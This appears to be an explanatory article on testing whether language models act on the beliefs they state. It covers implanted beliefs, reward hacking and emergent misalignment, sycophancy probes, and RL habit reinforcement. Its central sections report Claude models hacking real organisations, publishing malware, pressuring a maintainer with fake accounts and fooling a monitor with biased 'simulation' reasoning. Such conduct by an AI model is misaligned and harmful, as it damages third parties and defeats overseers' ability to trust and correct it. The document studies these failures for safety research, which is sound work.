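### Beliefs that did not control later learning

Whether a belief passes these tests should also help predict how the model will learn. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* using reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Learning to reward hack can cause emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow harmful task leads to broadly harmful behaviour. Telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable can prevent this. They asked whether a belief implanted before training would have the same effect.

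Researchers generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws in training environments. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on an equal mix of these documents and ordinary text. The fine-tuned model expressed this belief about reward hacking more often than the original did when questioned directly, in indirect tasks and in adversarial debates. It also assessed its own reward-hacking answers more favourably.

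Jose and Stastny next trained the models with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so a correct solution would fail them. The prompt described how to cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected answers. The models that learned to cheat did so on nearly every problem by the end of training. Jose and Stastny then averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would frame a colleague for misconduct.

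The four runs with the implanted belief scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and five runs without it scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, only the actual division produces a difference this large, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. Five runs that received the instruction during training scored about as low as models that never learned to hack.

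Some of this misalignment was present before reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised one measure, whether the model would sabotage a system built to monitor it, from about 0 to about 0.9. Reinforcement learning raised the average of the other measures from 0.298 to 0.432 in models with the implanted belief and from 0.265 to 0.298 in models without it, so the increase was still about four times as large in models with the belief.

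Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked reward hacking to bad behaviour, and that their documents failed to break the link and may have strengthened it. To check whether SDF could influence later learning at all, they trained another model on about 19,000 documents claiming that reward hackers favour consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their outcomes. After this model learned to hack, it gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had much effect alone. So SDF could create a new association that shaped later learning, though it had failed to override an existing one.

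This is strong evidence that the behavioural tests can mislead, and the researchers used about ten times as much synthetic text as Slocum and colleagues. But they tested only one model in one training environment, and they did not check whether the belief resembled genuine knowledge inside the model, which might have revealed the problem. The belief was also partly a value judgement about reward hacking, and a value may be harder to implant than a fact such as a baking temperature.

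### Beliefs that weakened under pushback

SDF requires a separate training run for each set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any fact placed between special tags in its system prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in the tags before each document, and then tested the model on facts it had not seen. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source.

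On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. On harder tests, the researchers compared their model with 25 SDF models that had each learned a single fact, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. When a question involved such a fact indirectly, for example by asking for the elevation of Canada's capital, the model used the fact nearly as often as the SDF models did. It did worse on events that happened after its training data ended, and tended to attribute them to the prompt.

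In the pushback test, the user asked about the fact, then asked whether the model was sure, and finally claimed to have checked authoritative references and found the opposite. The model counted as holding the belief only if it asserted the fact at the start and again after both challenges. The new model held its facts more often than the original model did with the fact in its prompt, but less often than the SDF models.

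Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. The model then did better under pushback, but still not as well as the SDF models. This training also made the belief rate less trustworthy, because the model could have learned to hide the source of a fact without believing it any more firmly.

For this reason, they also looked inside the model with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle layers into words the model is disposed to produce. In the original model, a false fact in the tags brought up words such as "false" and "incorrect", but in the trained model it brought them up no more than a true fact did. The trained model still yielded to pushback, even though the lens showed no sign of disbelief. Either the model accepted the fact but held it weakly, or its disbelief took a form that a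 list of such words does not capture.

The belief rates in these three studies are not directly comparable. Suppose 40 of 100 responses fit the false fact, 10 fit the true one and 50 are unclear. Slocum and colleagues would drop the unclear responses and report 80%, while Jose and Stastny would keep them in the total and report 40%. Sutradhar and Roger would also exclude any of the 40 responses that cited the prompt.

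### Beliefs that change with the context

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) raises a problem for all of these tests. To say that a model is lying, researchers must know that it believes the opposite of what it says. They often infer this from another conversation, but the inference fails if the belief changes between conversations.

Their main example is a system prompt telling Google's Gemini that it is Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen unless the researchers gave it convincing evidence or used prompts like those used to bypass a model's safeguards. Obedience to the system prompt does not easily explain this, because telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. In less plausible scenarios, such as playing a secret service agent, a single request to stop role-playing almost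 always made the model identify itself as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen may have changed what it believed about itself.

If so, an instruction to doubt a belief might change the belief instead of revealing it. Asking further questions doesn't settle which happened, because each question adds to the context. Slocum and colleagues found a similar effect with simulated web searches. When the search returned the true account of an implanted false fact, SDF models became much less likely to assert the false one. But when it returned the false account, the unmodified model accepted it to a similar degree for most types of fact, despite knowing the true one. A belief that gives way to authoritative evidence therefore isn't necessarily fake, since genuine knowledge can give way too. Testers should compare how well a model defends the belief with how well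 it defends something it clearly knows.

Smith and colleagues are right that no single test provides ground truth, but a combination of tests can rule out particular explanations. Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that the false facts were true. It did well on direct questions, but its apparent belief fell sharply when they told it to scrutinize its reasoning, or when a false answer would cause real harm. SDF models held on to plausible false facts in both situations, so simple pretence does not explain their answers. These tests can't guarantee that a model will behave the same way in an untested setting, as the reward-hacking experiment showed.

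### From implanted beliefs to acquired ones

The behavioural tests are the easiest to apply to beliefs that a model acquired in ordinary training, because they need only questions, a challenger and a judge. For example, the loan assistant may assume that members of minority religions are more reliable payers. A tester could ask it to estimate the default rate at a credit union that serves a minority congregation, have it write a credit-scoring rule, and then argue against the premise. Running the same tests on an uncontroversial fact about lending would show how strongly the assistant resists arguments against something it firmly knows.

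Slocum and colleagues knew the exact content of the belief and had a copy of the model without it, but a tester has to guess the premise and seldom has such a copy. The probes are also harder to transfer, because the standard probe was trained on general-knowledge questions and none of these studies showed that it works for generalizations about social groups or for values. Sutradhar and Roger excluded even facts about the model's own situation, such as whether it is being tested, from their claims about belief.

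SDF also imitates ordinary training imperfectly. Sutradhar and Roger found that it weakened the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. In pretraining, a claim appears in far more varied text, so beliefs acquired there could be better connected to the model's other beliefs.

Two findings probably do carry over to ordinary training. The probability that the unmodified model gave to a false answer predicted how well SDF would implant it, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation on most measures. Ordinary training may likewise most easily instil premises that a model already rates as probable. Slocum and colleagues also found that labelling each document as false at the top weakened belief only when the claims were egregiously false. A model could therefore absorb a plausible claim from text that explicitly rejects it.

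None of these experiments measured how deeply a model held a belief it had picked up as a by-product of imitating examples or being rewarded. Measuring that would require running the same indirect tasks and challenges on checkpoints from before and after that training.

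## Checking whether the premise a model states is the one it acts on

A tester with no particular premise in mind can ask the model which premise it is relying on, but then has to check whether the model acts on the premise it states.

### Asking a model what it assumes about its user

Chatbots often reassure people who ask whether they did something wrong, even when they did. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) call this social sycophancy. They suspected that models do this because they assume users want reassurance more than information. To test this, they collected personal advice questions, messages about conflicts, and Reddit forum posts by people who were in the wrong. For comparison, they added trivia questions, questions containing false beliefs about cancer, and ordinary chatbot conversations.

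Models were asked for their assumptions about users in two ways. In the open-ended version, the model describes its three most likely "mental models" of the user and gives each a probability. When a user felt left out because a friend had not invited her to a wedding, Llama 3.3 70B gave a probability of 0.5 to "hurt and seeking validation". "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the open-ended answers about advice and conflicts. In the structured version, the model scores nine assumptions from 0 to 1, including that the user wants validation, that the user is right, and that the user knows more about the situation than the model does.

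Another language model then rated the replies from 1 to 5 on three kinds of sycophancy: validating the user's feelings, being indirect, and accepting a doubtful framing of the problem. The assumption that a user wanted emotional support correlated with more validation (an average rank correlation of 0.62), and the assumption that the user was right correlated with more acceptance of the framing (0.47). But asking for the assumptions could itself make the next reply more sycophantic, so part of the correlation may arise because the model acts on an assumption it might not have used if it hadn't just written it down.

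To avoid relying on the written answer, Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from the user's prompt. They averaged the activations over the whole prompt to get h, and fitted

predicted score = v · h + b,

where v is a direction in the model's activations and b is a constant. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probes accounted for 64% of the variation in the scores on average, and for 91% in the case of emotional support. Probes trained on scores from GPT-4o or Gemini worked nearly as well on Llama's activations as probes trained on Llama's own scores. This suggests that the probes mostly detect what kind of question the user has asked, which all three models can recognize, and not something peculiar to Llama's view of the user.

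Steering gives better evidence that the assumptions affect behaviour. The researchers added v to the activations at strengths from −4 to 4 while the model wrote its reply. Strengthening the assumptions they expected to cause sycophancy increased validation, with rank correlations above 0.89 for all but three probes. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help reduced validation. These correlations measure how consistently the ratings rise or fall with steering strength, so they can be close to 1 even when the change is small. The effect on framing was consistent but small, and those on factual sycophancy, such as agreeing with a wrong trivia answer, were weak and noisy.

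One assumption had the opposite effect to the one predicted. Steering the model towards assuming that the user wanted objectivity made its replies more indirect, perhaps because it also made them less opinionated. A tester who relied on the assumption's name would have expected more direct replies.

Cheng and colleagues also trained probes to detect sycophancy itself and used them to steer the model. This reduced sycophancy about as well as steering with the assumption probes, but lowered a separate measure of reply quality by more than 50% at worst, compared with about 10%. They take this as a sign that the assumptions are a step between the question and the sycophantic reply. They acknowledge that the probe directions may capture related features of the language.

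The assumptions about what people want from an AI system often seem to be wrong. On the Reddit posts, 68% of participants thought the author wanted reassurance or empathy when they imagined the question going to other people, but only 54% expected it when they imagined asking an AI. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models learned the first expectation from human conversations and did not adjust it.

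### The same assumption with a different effect

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, put the same questions to models whose view of users they had changed. They used synthetic document fine-tuning to train separate copies of Qwen3-32B on documents about how people use AI assistants. Every version of the documents covered the same tasks and settings but gave users different motives. In the prosocial version most users wanted to help others, and in the antisocial version most wanted to exploit them.

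On 300 advice questions, the antisocial model was more inclined than the others to assume that the user wanted validation and less inclined to assume that they wanted objectivity. Yet it had the lowest ratings of any model on all three kinds of sycophancy, whereas the pattern that Cheng and colleagues found would suggest higher ones.

The open-ended answers offer a likely explanation. The antisocial model mentioned manipulation, deception, coercion or gaining an advantage in 36% of its descriptions of users, compared with 8% or less for the other models. It described one user as seeking "emotional leverage". A model that assumes someone wants validation in order to manipulate others may withhold it, so a high score for validation-seeking can go with different behaviour depending on what else the model assumes. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo, antisocial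 training again produced the lowest ratings for validation and framing.

This is compatible with the steering results, because Cheng and colleagues changed one assumption at a time, while Kumar and colleagues changed the model's general view of people. But it means a link between a stated assumption and behaviour in one model may not hold after further training.

Kumar and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a trust game. The model starts with $10 and chooses how much to send to a partner, who receives three times that amount and can return some of it. The models saw a record in which an AI-assistant user had returned generous amounts in ten earlier exchanges. The prosocial and antisocial models both predicted, when asked, that they would get back about $15 if they sent all $10. But the prosocial model sent about $8.60, and the antisocial model sent only $3.70. From their forecasts alone,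 the two models would have seemed to trust this partner equally.

### Claude models that took the internet for a simulation

In these experiments the stated premise was about a user's motives, and acting on a wrong premise led at worst to a bad reply. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines cases in which the stated premise was that a real network was fake. Claude models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve secret information. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In four incidents, the models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems.

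When Anthropic first described three of the incidents in July 2026, it said they were closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour, because the models regularly described the internet as a simulation in their reasoning. It withdrew that interpretation in September, and now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

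The most serious of the incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic restricts to selected organizations. The model published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's researchers used five methods to find out whether the model had acted on the premise that these events were simulated.

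They began by reading Mythos 5's chain of thought. In it, the model treated 72% of the results from its software tools as part of a simulation and did not address whether another 27% were real or simulated. It clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. In one of these, it reasoned that publishing the software in the real repository would be wrong, then concluded with fair confidence that the internet was simulated and carried on.

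Next, the researchers showed each tool result on its own to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% to be real. The comparison is not quite fair, because the copies were asked directly and the original model was not. But even if the original had silently judged every result it did not address to be real, its total would have been only 28%. Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence, but something in its earlier context changed how it interpreted it.

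Anthropic found what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. It also found recklessness, which it defines as a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when doing so could cause harm.

### Interrupting Mythos 5 with questions

The researchers also cut off the transcript at many points, inserted a question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and sampled its answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, about 88% of answers acknowledged a possible real-world effect. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 of 1,881. It was near zero when the model published the malicious software around action 1,400, although the model had by then collected far more evidence that the internet was real.

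Late in the run, the system condensed the model's long context into a summary for the second time. The share of answers acknowledging possible harm then jumped to about 40%. That jump is hard to explain if the model was simply reporting a settled belief. It fits better with answers that depend on how the context presents the situation.

The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of cases when asked normally, but in 27% when told that operators would not read its answer. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1–2% when the researchers asked why it was going ahead.

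Anthropic concludes that when two of Mythos 5's answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report of what it believes, but found no evidence that the model knew it was being misleading. The answers therefore do not show whether Mythos 5 used the premise that the situation was simulated to decide what to do, or adopted it to justify a decision it had already made.

### Resampling from edited transcripts

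Resampling can directly test whether a model acts on the premise it states. The researchers take the transcript up to a chosen point, edit something in it, and have the model continue from there many times. As in a paired-input test, they compare how often the model takes a given action with and without the edit. When the continuation runs for several turns, another Claude model simulates the tool results.

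Anthropic did this at two points, adding technical details that made the internet look either more real or more fake. At action 58, Mythos 5 was exploring the systems it could reach, and at action 67, it was about to commit to publishing the malicious software. At action 67, evidence that the internet was real raised the share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Its actions hardly changed. It acted outside the exercise in roughly 45% of continuations at action 67, whichever evidence it received, and in 74% to 89% at action 58.

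Then the researchers added a line stating that the system was a live host on the public internet, not a replica. After that, Mythos 5 never tried to publish the software by the original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

One explanation for the difference is that Mythos 5 was relying on a weaker premise than the one it stated. It may have needed only the possibility that the internet was simulated, however unlikely. A genuine-looking certificate makes a simulation less likely but doesn't rule it out. In one continuation, the model observed that the target looked real or was "a very complete simulation", and proceeded regardless. A flat statement that the system is live rules out a simulation. The search for a simulated alternative also fits this explanation, because it suggests that being able to describe the target as simulated still mattered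 to what the model did.

Another explanation is what Anthropic calls momentum, the tendency to continue an action because it has already begun. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the context, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. The line about the live host also came immediately before the model's next step, so its position may have contributed to its effect. Placing the line several turns earlier would help separate the two explanations.

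Resampling also has weaknesses. The inserted text and simulated tool results may not resemble what the model would encounter in real use. The earlier part of the transcript stays in place, so a model may continue harmful behaviour partly because that text shows it already behaving that way.

### The same model in a British test

A separate incident suggests that momentum played a large part. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it,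 but the maintainer refused.

Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of Anthropic's replays, but in only 13% when researchers edited its notes before the attack to warn that it could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when it had explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

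AISI ran its own investigation in simulated copies of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This is an unusually clear gap between a stated premise and an action. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

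The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI repeatedly edited the model's summary of its progress to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but this did not reduce the rate of attacks. So Anthropic's earlier finding that unambiguous evidence stopped Mythos 5 does not hold in general. The effect seems to depend on the warning's wording and position and on how far the attack has gone, but the two teams' edits differed in too many ways to say which matters most.

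### Reading the activations

Anthropic also checked Mythos 5's activations for signs that the model doubted its own account. It used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into a paragraph of explanation, and the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word, such as "perhaps".

The written reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated at 234 actions. For 44 of them (19%), the NLA explanation indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text did. The template lens detected words of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

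The researchers then applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of these (4%), the NLA's explanations repeatedly described the model as rationalizing, for instance as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that the NLA may only have been describing the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated.

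These results are weak evidence that Mythos 5 privately knew the internet was real. NLAs can produce false explanations, and the difference on the template lens is small. The 19% rate is hard to interpret unless we know how often an NLA wrongly labels a simulated environment as real. Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive on their own, although they suggest the same conclusion as the contradictory answers.

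Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But resampling is more informative about whether an action relied on a premise. It doesn't depend on the model reporting its own reasons accurately, and the written reasoning had led Anthropic to its mistaken first conclusion.

### Two models that relied on other premises

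The same methods gave a different result for an internal research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. The model's assigned target was shut down partway through the exercise, and the model reached the public internet while looking for it. The model used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real, decided that the internet was a complete replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system. When it later recognized the name of a real company, it declared that company out of scope and stopped.

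Its interpretation of the evidence was also biased. While deliberating, it took 31% of the evidence it found as signs of a real system, whereas a fresh copy judging each item separately took 66% that way. In 75% of replays of the deliberation, it concluded that the internet was simulated. Unlike Mythos 5, it admitted at least some bias every time the researchers asked.

The decision to stop may have been lucky. When the researchers resampled from the point where the model recognized the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. This fell to zero when they replaced the real name with a fictitious one. They also wrote the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning. The model always backed off when they wrote that the situation was real, and never when they wrote that the internet was simulated. With a neutral opening, it backed off 14% of the time.

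The research model's actions therefore depended on the premise it stated about reality. The contrast with Mythos 5 is inexact, because writing a conclusion into a model's reasoning is a stronger intervention than giving it evidence and letting it draw a conclusion. When the researchers gave the research model only unambiguous evidence that its environment was real, it did not attack the real targets, but it always began searching for simulated ones.

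Part of the problem may have been that the model had no acceptable way to give up. The researchers changed the instructions to let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, it then abandoned the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

Claude Opus 4.7 relied on a different premise. It found and attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in its exercise, and described the company as real in its reasoning. When asked whether this was a real operating company, it answered "yes" 89% of the time, but it also answered "yes" 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorized to access the system. It reasoned that anything with the right name that it could reach from the exercise network must be part of the exercise.

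Resampling confirmed that authorization mattered more than whether the company was real. In the unedited transcript, Opus 4.7 interacted with the company's system in about 69% of continuations. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old barely changed the rate, to about 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interactions only read information. A firm instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero.

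Opus 4.7 almost never examined this premise without prompting. In 1.5% of replays, its reasoning included a question about who owned the system or whether the model had permission. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that the authorization did not. An auditor who tested only the premise that the environment was a simulation would have found no effect and might have concluded that no premise mattered.

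### Stated premises that mislead a monitor

Developers also use written reasoning to catch harmful behaviour. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of actions, because the repeated statements that the environment was simulated led it to classify the activity as permitted. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50%.

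Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not always help, since it caught the research model only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. Comparing a monitor's verdicts with and without the chain of thought could reveal cases like that of Mythos 5, in which the model uses its reasoning to explain away what its actions show.

Outside confirmation of Anthropic's account is still limited. Language models did most of the grading, and Anthropic's staff could not check every result. The company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, initially for eight weeks. As of late October 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings from it. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's August risk report, not on an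 investigation of the incidents.

### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic then looked for the origin of the biased reasoning. It built 12 simulated scenarios to provoke it, ran each one five times on every model, and had another model score the severity from 1 (best) to 10. Most earlier models in the Claude 4 series averaged between 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6. Mythos Preview, released before Mythos 5, averaged 2.4, so the decline was not steady.

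These scores do not explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than older models. In a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution, it took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 21% for Opus 4.6, which scored worse on biased reasoning. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Even in the harmful runs, both newer models correctly said that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because they recognize evaluations.

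The researchers also searched the reinforcement learning runs of five models for milder forms of the behaviour, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because the tests would not check for it. A classifier flagged about 2% to 4% of training episodes. The rate fell during training for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 and stayed roughly flat for the other three. Anthropic concludes that reinforcement learning does not seem to have consistently encouraged biased reasoning.

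Another search found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its environment was simulated. Most of these cases were in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. In some of these tasks, the intended solution was unavailable, and the model tried guessing passwords or inventing data instead. The websites were simulated, so the model's premise was correct. Anthropic suggests that training in so many simulated environments may incline models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

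That is a plausible route to silent reinforcement, but these findings don't establish it. In the computer tasks, the excuse became less common as Mythos 5 trained, falling from about 0.65% of episodes to 0.14%. But those tasks did not include a real network, so the decline doesn't show how the model will apply the premise on one. The classifiers also depended on what the model wrote, so they would miss cases in which it relied on the premise without stating it. They would be even less reliable if training had exposed the chain of thought to reward.

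Anthropic found no single root cause but identified a decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included tasks that were impossible for legitimate reasons and rewarded the model for accepting failure. The other left these tasks out and penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

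A later experiment supports that judgement. The researchers took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and continued training it with a larger set of such tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. This is fairly good evidence that such training reduces biased reasoning. The experiment doesn't show where the bias came from, because the checkpoint already had it before the two training runs diverged.

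## How training reinforces behaviour nobody chose

Anthropic could not trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to a single cause. OpenAI traced its models' goblin metaphors to a reward, largely because it could search for the word "goblin". Reinforcement learning could strengthen either habit in the same way, because it usually scores a whole output without separating the part that earned the score from the rest.

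### One score for every word

Many methods of reinforcement learning for language models use a policy gradient. The policy, π, is the model viewed as a set of probabilities over what to write. The gradient is the direction in which to move the weights, θ, to raise the expected reward. In the simplest version, the model writes an output y in response to a prompt x, and training changes the weights by

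Δθ = η · A · ∇ log π(y | x).

Here η is the step size and A is the advantage, which measures how much better than average the output scored. The last term is the direction that makes this output more probable. The update therefore raises the output's probability when A is positive and lowers it when A is negative.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, gives each output a score, called its advantage, by comparing it with other outputs for the same prompt. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and that GRPO multiplies every term by the same advantage. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem and gets four right. Each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If a right answer happens to compare a variable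 to a goblin, the update makes that comparison more likely along with the algebra.

Most incidental features don't grow this way for long. If goblins are equally common in right and wrong answers, the upward and downward pushes roughly cancel over many problems. But a feature that appears slightly more often in rewarded answers keeps growing.

To see how fast, consider only whether an output contains the habit. Chen and colleagues use an idealized update in which each option's probability is multiplied by e^(ηA) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The odds of the habit, p/(1 − p), therefore grow by a factor of e^(ηd) per step, where d is the average advantage of outputs with the habit minus that of outputs without it. With η = 0.1 and d = 0.5, the factor is e^0.05, or about 1.05. After n steps,

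odds after n steps = starting odds × e^(0.05n).

A habit that appears in 1% of outputs starts with odds of 1/99. The first step raises its frequency to 1.05%, a change that nobody would notice by comparing a few outputs. The habit appears in only 2.7% of outputs after 20 steps and 11% after 50. After 100 steps, its odds have grown by a factor of e^5 (about 148) to 1.5, so it appears in 60% of outputs.

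Real training is less regular. At a rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight outputs contain no example of the habit, so growth is usually slower and noisier at first. Developers also often penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the policy that is optimal under such a penalty:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

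where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the habit adds 0.1 to the reward and β is 0.02, its odds again rise by a factor of e^5. The penalty puts a limit on the habit, but a small difference in reward can still take it from 1% to 60%.

### Following the goblins back to a reward

When OpenAI first checked for creature words after launching GPT-5.1, it found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Neither figure seemed alarming at the time. A few months later, users and employees noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

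The prompt could explain part of this, since it told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". But the word had also become more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected training. It used Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs on the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward scored those with the creature words higher on average.

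OpenAI did not give the number of datasets or the size of the difference. The smallest number of datasets that could produce this percentage is 21, with 16 positive. If each were equally likely to go either way, at least 16 of the 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. Assuming the datasets are independent, the direction is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the percentage doesn't show how strongly the reward favoured goblins.

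The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked creature words during training with and without that prompt, and their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. The worked example suggests that if the two conditions share the weights that produce the habit, an update can multiply its odds by a similar factor in each, even though the starting rates are very different. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. An otherwise identical training run without the Nerdy reward would have tested that conclusion more directly.

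Supervised fine-tuning could then spread the habit further. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as training examples, so an output that scored well partly because it mentioned a goblin can teach a later model to write about goblins. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were justified. These examples could help explain why the habit returned in GPT-5.5, which launched without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI also filtered the training data, because removing the reward would not have removed the examples.

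### Auditing rewards for other habits

Developers can use the same procedure on any behaviour they can recognize in an output. They start by comparing its frequency across products, prompts and settings to find where it is concentrated. Then they take rollouts from training, group them by task, and calculate for each reward signal

uplift = average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it.

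Comparing outputs on the same task helps developers avoid mistaking a behaviour that is just common on easy tasks for one that earns reward. They can then track the behaviour over training, both where the reward applies and where it doesn't, and search for it in the data intended for later models.

A positive uplift can occur even when the behaviour itself didn't earn the reward. For example, playful answers may mention goblins more often but score higher because they are playful. To test whether the word itself raises the score, a developer can replace "goblin" with an ordinary word and rescore the otherwise unchanged answer. This applies the paired-input test from the loan experiment to the reward instead of the model. Retraining without the suspect reward would show whether that reward caused the habit to grow.

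This procedure works unusually well for a rare word like "goblin". A text search finds every instance in billions of words with almost no computation, and few ordinary answers have reason to mention goblins, so a rise stands out. Detecting a disposition such as overconfidence requires a classifier, which makes mistakes. Suppose 1% of outputs are overconfident, and a classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the others. Only about 16% of the flagged outputs will be overconfident, so comparing the rewards of flagged and unflagged outputs will greatly understate any difference in reward between overconfident outputs and the rest.

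The loan assistant's preference for minority religions would be even harder to trace. Sorting rollouts on the same task would not reveal it, because they all concern the same applicant. An auditor would have to create pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's religion, collect assessments of both, and check whether leniency towards one group earns a higher reward.

### Gains from random rewards

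Training can also strengthen a habit that the reward doesn't favour. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model, using GRPO with five different rewards. Before this training, it solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard benchmark.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
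| Majority vote | The original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that was the original model's most common one | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting an answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Much of the improvement came from the model writing Python code more often, which it already did in 65.0% of its answers before the training. It had no way to run the code, so it had to predict the output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time. For answers without code, the paper gives 28.0% in one place and 35.0% in another. Training on random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

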